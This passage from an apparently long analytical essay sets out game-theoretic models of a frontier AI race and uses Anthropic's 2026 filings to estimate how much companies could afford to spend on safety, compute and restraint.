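The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as the leader's safety level is at most its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.25. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to win, which would give it a payoff of 0.05, the same as letting the leader win (0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with 0.3, which is better than the 0.1 it would get by staying behind. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.8 can choose complete safety.

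### Slack from profit and slack from a lead

This result does not take money into account. Cash lets a company survive a delay, but it needs a technical lead to delay and still finish first. A company with $100 billion and no lead could pay for years of testing, but in the model an equally capable rival would overtake it if it took any precautions. A company with a lead of 0.8 and enough cash for six months could be completely safe if its precautions took less than six months.

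A company can spend profit on researchers and compute to extend its lead, and a lead can bring in more profit, as it does for Roe's winners while they stay ahead. But money spent on going faster isn't available for caution, and rivals may match the spending. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on the size of the market.

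*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes profits in its model, but their level does not affect a firm's decision to stop. Two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop, and each advance risks a disaster that ends all profits. A firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as the next advance would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster.

The source of a company's wealth can affect whether it should keep developing AI, even when the amount does not. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 2% but carry a 1% chance of ending them. If those profits are worth $10 billion, the company gains $200 million against an expected loss of $100 million. If they are worth $1 trillion, it gains $20 billion against an expected loss of $10 billion. It continues in both cases. But if nine tenths of the $1 trillion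 comes from a business that better AI would not improve, the gain falls to $2 billion while the expected loss stays at $10 billion, so the company should stop.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also studied how the risk of disaster changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. The results depend on µ, the highest capability a team can have. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the full difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When µ is 10, it gains the team a tenth of that difference. The table was calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.8.

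| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Every team's capability | 59% | 79% | 7.8% | 18% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues say that extra teams "certainly" increase the risk when teams know only their own capability but skill matters less. By their own formula, however, three teams are slightly safer than two if enmity is below 1/7.

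Surprisingly, risk in the model is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because no team then knows that a rival is close behind. The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that danger rises the more teams know. The table shows an exception, which the paper discusses. When µ is 1, full information is slightly safer than private information.

Knowing how capable a rival is is not the same as having its technology. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, so they still race to some extent.

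### When the company behind gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always means less safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. The players in their model learn over time, and a player that understands the technology better can get the same performance with less risk, so a laggard that catches up may become more careful.

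Whether a laggard gambles before then depends on enmity and on how well its less advanced technology works. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose to a safe rival unless it deploys now, and deploying carries a 10% chance of disaster. It values a disaster at 0, the rival's victory at 1 − *e* and its own at 1, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. In this simplified version, it gambles if its chance of winning is more than 10% × (1 − *e*)/*e*. That threshold is 2.5% when enmity is 0.8 and 40% when enmity is 0.2. A company that cannot win has no reason to gamble, so the most dangerous rival may be one that is behind and desperate but still capable of winning.

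*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than others did. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done before. Together with the guessing game in which only losers became more dishonest, this is weak evidence that falling behind changes behaviour, though neither experiment involved companies.

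### A race that every company would rather avoid

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this kind of race as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care than the others.

In the Armstrong model, if two evenly matched teams both choose complete safety, chance decides the winner. At an enmity of 0.8, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.2, so each team can expect 0.6. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.99 wins for certain and expects 0.99. Its rival then has reason to go slightly lower, and this continues until neither team takes any precautions and both expect 0.

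Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- The companies trust one another.
- They share large gains if all of them cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- All of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

A rich company can better survive the losses in the third condition, but its money doesn't reduce the gain from cheating. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They regard this as a worst case rather than a realistic description, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

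Gan estimates how much a commercial prize might matter. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies divide their compute among serving customers, safety, and research that makes models more capable. A faster company is more likely to win the prize, but speed raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's stake.

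| Scenario | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace set for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

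With three companies racing, each accepts another month of delay only if delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083 a month. Under a common rule for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference arises because a company that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize, while a delay for everyone leaves the odds unchanged. Gan also finds that when only one company adopts the common pace, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, so acting alone achieves much less than a rule that bound them all.

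These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, which largely builds in the conclusion that the contest matters. He also left revenue from customers out of the companies' goals. This amounts to assuming that current profit has no effect on restraint, so the model cannot be used to test whether it does.

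### Harm that falls on other people

In the Armstrong model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so even a reckless team has some reason to be careful. That reason disappears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the replacement argument in its purest form. The risk is the same whoever deploys first, so it doesn't affect the players' decisions, and they race as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe.

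*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on the player that ignores safety. A careful company could then benefit from waiting for a careless rival to fail. But private risk doesn't necessarily stop a desperate laggard from gambling. The main results about such laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* still hold in a version where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

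A disaster caused by AI might also hurt other people far more than the company responsible. Suppose each company would lose only a tenth of the prize in a disaster. To win, a follower that is 0.2 behind must accept a chance of disaster 20 percentage points higher than the leader's. That extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 2% of the prize, while winning instead of losing is worth 80% of the prize at an enmity of 0.8, so the follower will overtake even a completely safe leader. For harms of this kind, the Armstrong model overstates how careful companies would be. Gan's common rule has a similar gap, because it maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses.

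### When safety also helps a company win

Every unit of safety in the Armstrong model costs a unit of speed. Some real safety work also makes a product better. Suppose this recovers a share *b* of what safety costs a team in the race. A team's score is then its capability minus (1 − *b*) times its safety level, and the highest safety the leader can keep becomes

Δ / (*e*(1 − *b*)).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.25 if safety work recovered none of its cost, 0.5 if it recovered half, and complete safety if it recovered three quarters. Reliability work might recover that much, but tests for rare catastrophes probably would not.

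Better safety technology can also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, if every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a stronger effect, in which states deploy a powerful technology instead of a weaker version because it has become somewhat safer, and the total risk can rise as a result.

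A company's safety also depends on how fast the whole industry moves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation in their work, so they make less progress before a more capable one arrives. A team in the Armstrong model can always achieve complete safety by giving up enough speed, but in a fast industry, the research a company needs may not exist yet.

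### When several companies can prosper

If the company in second place can still make good money, enmity is low and a company with a short lead can be much more cautious. Suppose the company with the doubtful model is three weeks ahead of its rival, and its chance of a safe release rises evenly from zero with no testing to certainty after twelve weeks. If it would lose 80% of the prize by coming second, it can test for just under four weeks before the rival has reason to overtake, compared with all twelve if it would lose only 25%.

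The size of the winner's advantage is one of the most important assumptions in these models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, varies it from nothing to the whole prize. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Askell and colleagues add that the first company into a market may have no lasting advantage, since later ones can learn from its research and from how customers respond. They also note that AI development may have no finishing line, in which case companies would compete continually to stay ahead, and a larger lead would give the leader less reason to sacrifice safety.

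In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that both keep earning money. A firm's profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's improves. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm's technology moves ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, while safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow faster by 0.5. If one races while the other races regardless, it gains 1. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

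- Below 0.5, racing is worth the danger to both firms, and they cannot sustain a slower pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

In one example between the two limits, a leader would lose about 1.5% of its expected profits by slowing down against a rival that never slows down, so it races. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the same leader gives up its lead, and both firms stay within the limits of safety knowledge. This requires no contract or concern for the public, but both firms must fear losing their own profits in a disaster, and they may not if the harm would fall mainly on other people.

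Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it gains more the longer it can keep a new model private. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint therefore survives only if firms reveal new models quickly enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing more about rivals is more dangerous than knowing nothing. This is because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can use information only to decide how many precautions to drop, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and respond if one speeds up.

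## How profitable are the frontier AI companies, and how much could they spend on safety?

The race models show when a company gains by taking care, but not how much it could afford to spend on safety. For years outsiders could only guess, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published financial accounts. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 gave its results through the end of June, and the November 2 amendment added the third quarter.

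### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The table sets out Anthropic's results in the same way as those of the invented company at the start.

| January to June 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Cost of serving customers | −2.38 |
| **Gross profit** | **13.91** |
| Partner fees and marketing | about −3.2 |
| Research, training, administration and other costs | about −11.4 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |

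Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, up from 12% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue had grown 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers had little more than doubled. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. The two approximate lines in the table are calculated from that 66% and the operating loss.

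Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute for all purposes. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) includes in this figure fees to cloud providers, rented data centres, leased equipment and energy. Tom's Hardware estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the spending and free users for at most another $640 million. That would leave at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

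These results were far better than the previous year's. In 2025 Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). That loss included $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright case.

### From profit to loss in one quarter

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
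| First quarter | $4.73bn | about $3.4bn | −$1.67bn |
| Second quarter | $11.56bn | about $5.6bn | +$0.97bn |
| Third quarter | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | −$0.57bn |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company named two main causes, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. It also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations to charity. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

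The donation charge affected Anthropic's third-quarter result more than the headlines suggest. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, more than covering the increase of about $4.3 billion in compute costs. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost exactly the same margin as in the second quarter.

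Still, the operating loss would have disappeared if long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity as the short-term compute for 12% less. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune (2026), so this pressure on its profits may last for some time.

### Why the net loss was $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. Very little of this came from running the business. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the breakdown:

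- $94.3 billion came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments.
- $10.4 billion came mainly from the way Anthropic had to record its financing agreements with partners.
- $1.26 billion was the operating loss.

Interest and smaller items reduced the total by about $1.9 billion.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* explains that Anthropic raised billions of dollars this way from backers such as Amazon and Google. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may take 100 million shares instead of repayment. When a share is worth $10, the note is worth $1 billion. If the share rises to $50, the note is worth $5 billion, and the company records a $4 billion loss because the note it owes is now worth more. The other shareholders bear a cost, since they own a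 smaller part of the company than if it had sold those shares for $50 each. But the company pays out no cash, so the loss doesn't reduce what it can spend on safety.

### What "adjusted" profit leaves out

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which rose from $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.5 billion in the third, while the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Sacra, an investment research firm, says in its profile *Anthropic* that the adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts but include the costs of training and short-term compute.

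Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over nine months, but an adjusted profit of $4.08 billion. Donations account for about $2.1 billion of the difference and share-based pay for most of the rest. Shares are still pay, and if they lost their appeal, Anthropic would have to offer cash or lose staff. The ordinary operating result is therefore a better guide to whether the company earns an economic rent, though adjusted profit is a fair guide to what it could spend in the coming year.

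### How solid is the 85%?

Two accounting choices make the gross margin look a little higher than it might otherwise. The first, noted by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, First Read*, is that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue and records the cloud company's cut under sales and marketing rather than as a cost of serving customers. This choice hardly changes the margin. Even if the whole $3.2 billion of partner fees and marketing consisted of such cuts, excluding them from revenue would lower first-half revenue to $13.1 billion and the gross margin to 82%.

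The second choice is how to classify the compute used by free users. Counting it as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin to about 81%, and making both changes would lower it to about 77%, which would still be a good margin for a software company.

They also cover a period when customers wanted more from Claude than Anthropic had the compute to supply, so little of its capacity was idle. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has warned its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

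### Is training an investment or a running cost?

Whether a high gross margin means a high rent depends on how one treats the cost of training. Amodei has argued that each model should be judged as a separate business. Dubach recounts his example in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion training a second model, so it reports a loss of $800 million that year, although the first model earned twice its training cost. If the second model earns $2 billion in 2025 and the company spends $10 billion on a third, the loss grows to $8 billion, although the second model also earned twice its training cost.

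Anthropic's results fit this account quite well. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put the company's compute bill for 2025 at $7.3 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left after paying for serving, partners and marketing. The comparison is relevant because much of the work behind the models it was selling had been done earlier. It leaves out researchers' pay, but the return is still very high.

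But a developer keeps earning money from a model only while that model is close to the best available. Dubach objects that if the leading developers stopped training new models, open-source models would catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. On this view, training a model is like buying the steel mill's furnace, except that the model has to be replaced after about a year.

Suppose each model costs $9 billion to train, stays on sale for twelve months and brings in $1 billion a month after the costs of serving and selling it. The company collects $12 billion per model, but must spend $9 billion of that on training the next one. The remaining $3 billion has to cover overheads and the investors' return, and only what is left after that is rent. If the company skipped one round of training, it would free $9 billion for other uses but would then have an outdated model to sell.

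A company therefore has to keep investing in training, and most of Anthropic's 85% isn't rent. Some of it could become rent if every company trained more slowly, because each would then need to spend less to keep its place, but a company acting alone cannot count on the others slowing down.

Anthropic may have earned a rent of about $700 million in the second quarter, its best. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so on balance it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money. A 10% annual return on that would be under $250 million a quarter, and the second quarter's operating profit was $974 million. But one quarter is a short record, and the rent had disappeared by the next.

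Shareholders who bought in November paid for much more than this. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, based on the offer price of $83 a share. A 10% annual return on that is $110 billion, in growth or in profit. Roe's argument concerns buyers like these, who have paid in advance for the company's future rents.

### Slack from money already raised

Anthropic's bank balance gives it much more room to spend than its profits do. Its operations added to that balance in the first nine months of 2026, bringing in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra. This is compatible with an operating loss because share-based pay and the donation charge count as expenses but use no cash. Interest also helped, with the company's cash earning more than $1 billion in the first half of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. *Anthropic's S-1, by the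 numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts spending on equipment at only $482 million for the same six months.

At the end of June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI (2026). Anthropic held $131.8 billion on September 30 and then sold shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement to six technology companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing for shares sold by existing shareholders, so some of this money may have gone to them. Anthropic's cash after the sale was therefore at most about $239 billion, not counting any other changes since September 30.

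If revenue stopped altogether, the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year would come out of this balance, leaving up to $169 billion. In practice, customers' payments would cover much of the $69.8 billion. The commitments due after that year are far larger, and they are the main reason not to treat the whole balance as free to spend.

Lenders can add to a company's slack, though usually for a particular purpose. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes roughly $35 billion of debt for the Google chips that Anthropic will use, and $15.2 billion of loans for data centres to house them. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But these lenders are relying on long-term payments that Anthropic has promised and has to earn the money to make, so they might be less willing to finance a year of extra testing.

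### OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. PYMNTS reported that its revenue reached about $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, but that figure is unaudited. OpenAI's forecasts are older and even less certain. The business newsletter ARPU cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028 and planned to burn about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic.

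OpenAI's planned loss of $74 billion is partly a choice, since it could train fewer models. With a loss that large, any money it had to spare would come almost entirely from its investors. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would add about 1.4% to the loss, so investors willing to fund the rest could easily fund that too. If they cut their funding, safety would have to compete for money with everything else.

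Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses show how little a smaller company may have to spare. Zhipu had revenue of about 191 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025 and spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent about $180 million on research. Their gross margins were roughly 50% and 23%, respectively. Both have grown since, but at that stage they relied on investors' money and could not have funded any restraint from sales. A rival with Anthropic's reserves could have outlasted them at almost any level of caution.

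### What companies disclose about safety spending

Frontier AI companies do not usually publish a safety budget. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, its announcement, reproduced by its investor GIC (2026), listed safety and interpretability research, more compute and a wider range of products as uses for the money, without giving an amount for any of them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to make it look more like an ordinary business.

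Total safety spending would be hard to define, because some safety research also improves the product, and a company could raise its reported safety budget just by relabelling such work. The cost of individual measures is easier to estimate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a system that screens what users ask and what the model answers, and found that it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version added only about 1%. On serving costs of $2.38 billion, the original system would add about $560 million and the newer version about $24 million. Such research can make a safeguard affordable for companies with much thinner margins.

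Some safety costs are lost sales. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of these customers were dangerous, since breaking commercial terms may harm only Anthropic. Removing them all would cost Anthropic less than this revenue, because it could sell the freed compute to other customers.

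Staff are cheap by comparison. If the company with the doubtful model assigned 200 people to three more months of testing, at $1 million a year each in pay and overheads, it would cost $50 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every seven hours in the third quarter. Sales lost to the delay would be a separate cost, and probably a much bigger one.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a safety budget in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had taken second place to products. That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing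 people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. At Anthropic, for example, a fifth of the 2025 compute bill is about $1.5 billion, which is less than 4% of the $39 billion a year the company was spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

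### What 1%, 5% or 20% of compute would cost

The table shows what Anthropic would have paid for extra compute equal to a given share of its total bill, on top of what it already spent on safety.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | First nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of compute | $56m | $99m | $188m |
| 5% of compute | $278m | $493m | $940m |
| 20% of compute | $1.1bn | $2.0bn | $3.8bn |
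| Operating result | +$974m | −$567m | −$1.26bn |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.2bn | $2.5bn | $4.1bn |

In the second quarter, spending an extra 1% on safety would have taken 6% of operating profit, and an extra 5% would have taken more than a quarter. An extra 20% would have turned the profit into a loss. In the third quarter there was no operating profit, so even an extra 1% would have come from cash.

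Anthropic's cash could cover a 20% increase in its compute bill for several years. At the third quarter's rate, the increase would cost $7.9 billion a year. Setting aside the November share sale and the $69.8 billion due within a year, Anthropic has $62 billion, enough to cover the increase for nearly eight years. But its compute bill almost tripled between the first quarter and the third. If the bill doubled every year from now on, the $62 billion would last just over three years.

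Compute may be a tighter limit than money, however. Anthropic has been short of it, so a safety team that needs more quickly may have to take it from other users inside the company. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used to serve paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If Anthropic had diverted 1% of its third-quarter compute from serving average customers, it would have freed $99 million worth of compute but could have lost around $670 million in sales. The real loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic would turn away its least valuable business first.

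The company could instead take the compute from research, which would not reduce current revenue. But a fifth of all compute is about 30% of what went to training, research and internal use in the first half, and losing that would slow the next model. An AI company in a boom can easily afford caution but gives up a lot for it, just as the metal mines had the most to lose by stopping when prices were high.

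### The $2 billion for charity

In the third quarter, Anthropic's charge for matching its employees' charitable donations was almost as large as 20% of its compute costs. The charge was non-cash (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which suggests that Anthropic is giving shares rather than money. Over nine months, the programme came to about 6% of operating costs. Anthropic told investors it expects to devote more resources to public-benefit work in future, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own holdings to charity, as CNN Chile reports.

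This is a real sacrifice by shareholders. But it came when capital was plentiful, much like the social spending that Hong and colleagues found rose and fell with the dot-com boom. We don't know whether Anthropic would be as generous if its share price fell.

The charge also shows that a company can give away $2 billion in a quarter without becoming less competitive. The gift didn't take compute from customers or delay a model, and it may have helped Anthropic recruit people who want to give money away. A safety team that used $2 billion of compute would have left the company with less compute to sell or delayed its next model.

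## Can frontier AI companies keep their prices above cost?

Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 could have two sources. Customers may prefer Claude enough to pay far more than it costs to serve them, or AI companies may have too little compute to serve everyone, so buyers bid up the price. Margin from customer preference can last as long as the preference does, but margin from the compute shortage will shrink as new data centres open. A company that plans to fund restraint from its margin needs to know how much comes from each source.

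### The markup rule

Economists measure customers' sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1%. A single company's pricing depends on its own elasticity, measured with rivals' prices unchanged. This can be high even if people would keep buying AI from some company at almost any price.

When a company raises its price by 1%, it earns 1% of the price more on every sale it keeps. It also loses some sales, and each lost sale costs it the difference between price and cost. Raising the price pays until the loss equals the gain, so at the most profitable price

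(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity.

| Company's own elasticity | Gross margin | Price if serving a customer costs $15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 83% | $90 |
| 2 | 50% | $30 |
| 5 | 20% | $18.75 |

A 20% margin is what each firm earned in the earlier five-firm example, where fixed costs used up all of it.

By the same rule, Anthropic's 85% margin implies an elasticity of about 1.18, meaning that a 10% price rise would reduce its sales by only about 12%. That would be a remarkably small loss in a market with several capable rivals. Counting all its partner fees and marketing as costs of making a sale lowers the margin to 66% and raises the implied elasticity to only about 1.5. But both estimates assume that Anthropic could serve everyone who wanted to buy at its price, and it could not.

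### High margins without loyalty

Imagine ten companies that sell identical models and pay $15 to serve each unit. At a price of *P* dollars, buyers want 200 − *P* units in total. If the companies together have only enough compute for 100 units, the price settles at $100, because that is the price at which buyers want 100 units. Every company then has a gross margin of 85%, even though their models are identical. A company that cut its price would attract customers it had no compute to serve, and would earn less from those it already had.

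| Total capacity | Price | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 units | $100 | 85% |
| 150 units | $50 | 70% |
| 210 units | $15 | 0% |

With capacity for 210 units, any nine of the companies can serve the whole market, so the tenth must match their price or sell nothing, and the price falls to cost. But demand may also grow. If buyers wanted twice as much at every price, 200 units would still sell for $100 each. The margin therefore depends on whether compute grows faster than demand.

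A shortage also protects weaker companies, because customers the best company cannot serve have to buy elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an early paper by the economist Andrey Fradkin, suggests that limited capacity may stop any one developer from capturing the market.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's lack of compute, OpenAI's gains in market share, and some businesses' move to cheaper open models. The lack of compute fits the shortage explanation, while the move to open models suggests that customers have acceptable alternatives. OpenAI's gains fit either explanation, since some of its new customers may have wanted Claude but been unable to get enough of it.

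### What 900% retention measures

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026. Net revenue retention is the amount a company's customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. Anthropic's figure includes any customer that paid at least $1 in the same quarter of the previous year but leaves out its Pro and Max subscribers, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history*. The data company Snowflake reported about 150% when it listed its shares, and in June 2026 PitchBook (2026) estimated only 140% to 170% for Anthropic.

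Fast growth inflates the retention figure because many customers were only trying the product a year earlier. Suppose 100 businesses each spent $1,000 on a trial. A year later, 40 have left, 58 still spend $1,000, and two have put the product into general use and spend $421,000 each. Total spending has risen from $100,000 to $900,000, so retention is 900% even though 40% of the customers have left.

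The high figure is good evidence that customers who adopted Claude found many more uses for it, but it is weaker evidence of pricing power, since a customer's spending can rise ninefold when usage rises twentyfold and the price falls by more than half.

### Paying for the newest model

According to Anthropic's filing, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, model versions less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently want the newest models and pay Anthropic's price for them. The figure also shows that Anthropic could expect to earn little from its older models.

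*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this market. It uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can supply, kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. New versions usually cost about the same as the ones they replaced. The average price buyers paid per token, the small piece of text by which developers charge, stayed roughly the same throughout 2025, while the typical model in use improved from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of test results.

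The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Work that needed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost about a thousandth as much two years later. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026 and argues that competition, rather than better technology, became the main cause after May 2024.

A developer can therefore hold its price only by replacing its model before others catch up. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic warns in its filing, cited in the same article, that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. If free models can catch up with a closed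 model in four months, a developer that improves its models more slowly risks lower prices as well as lost sales.

### Cheap open models

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar test results. Yet open models processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. The researchers suggest that the tests may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers may avoid open models because of concerns about privacy, reputation or customer support. Either explanation would give closed developers some pricing power.

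Open models have since made large gains on at least one platform. Yeni Şafak reports that their share of the text processed on Vercel, a service for software developers, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the money spent there.

These figures are compatible because open models are much cheaper. If half of all tokens cost $10 per million and the other half cost $1, the cheaper half accounts for only 9% of spending. Customers seem to be moving routine work to open models and keeping Claude for work where a better answer is worth the price. Demirer and colleagues found a similar division by task, with programmers using much more capable models than translators did. Anthropic can lose a lot of routine work without losing much revenue, as long as open models do not become good enough for the difficult work too.

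### The price cuts of 2026

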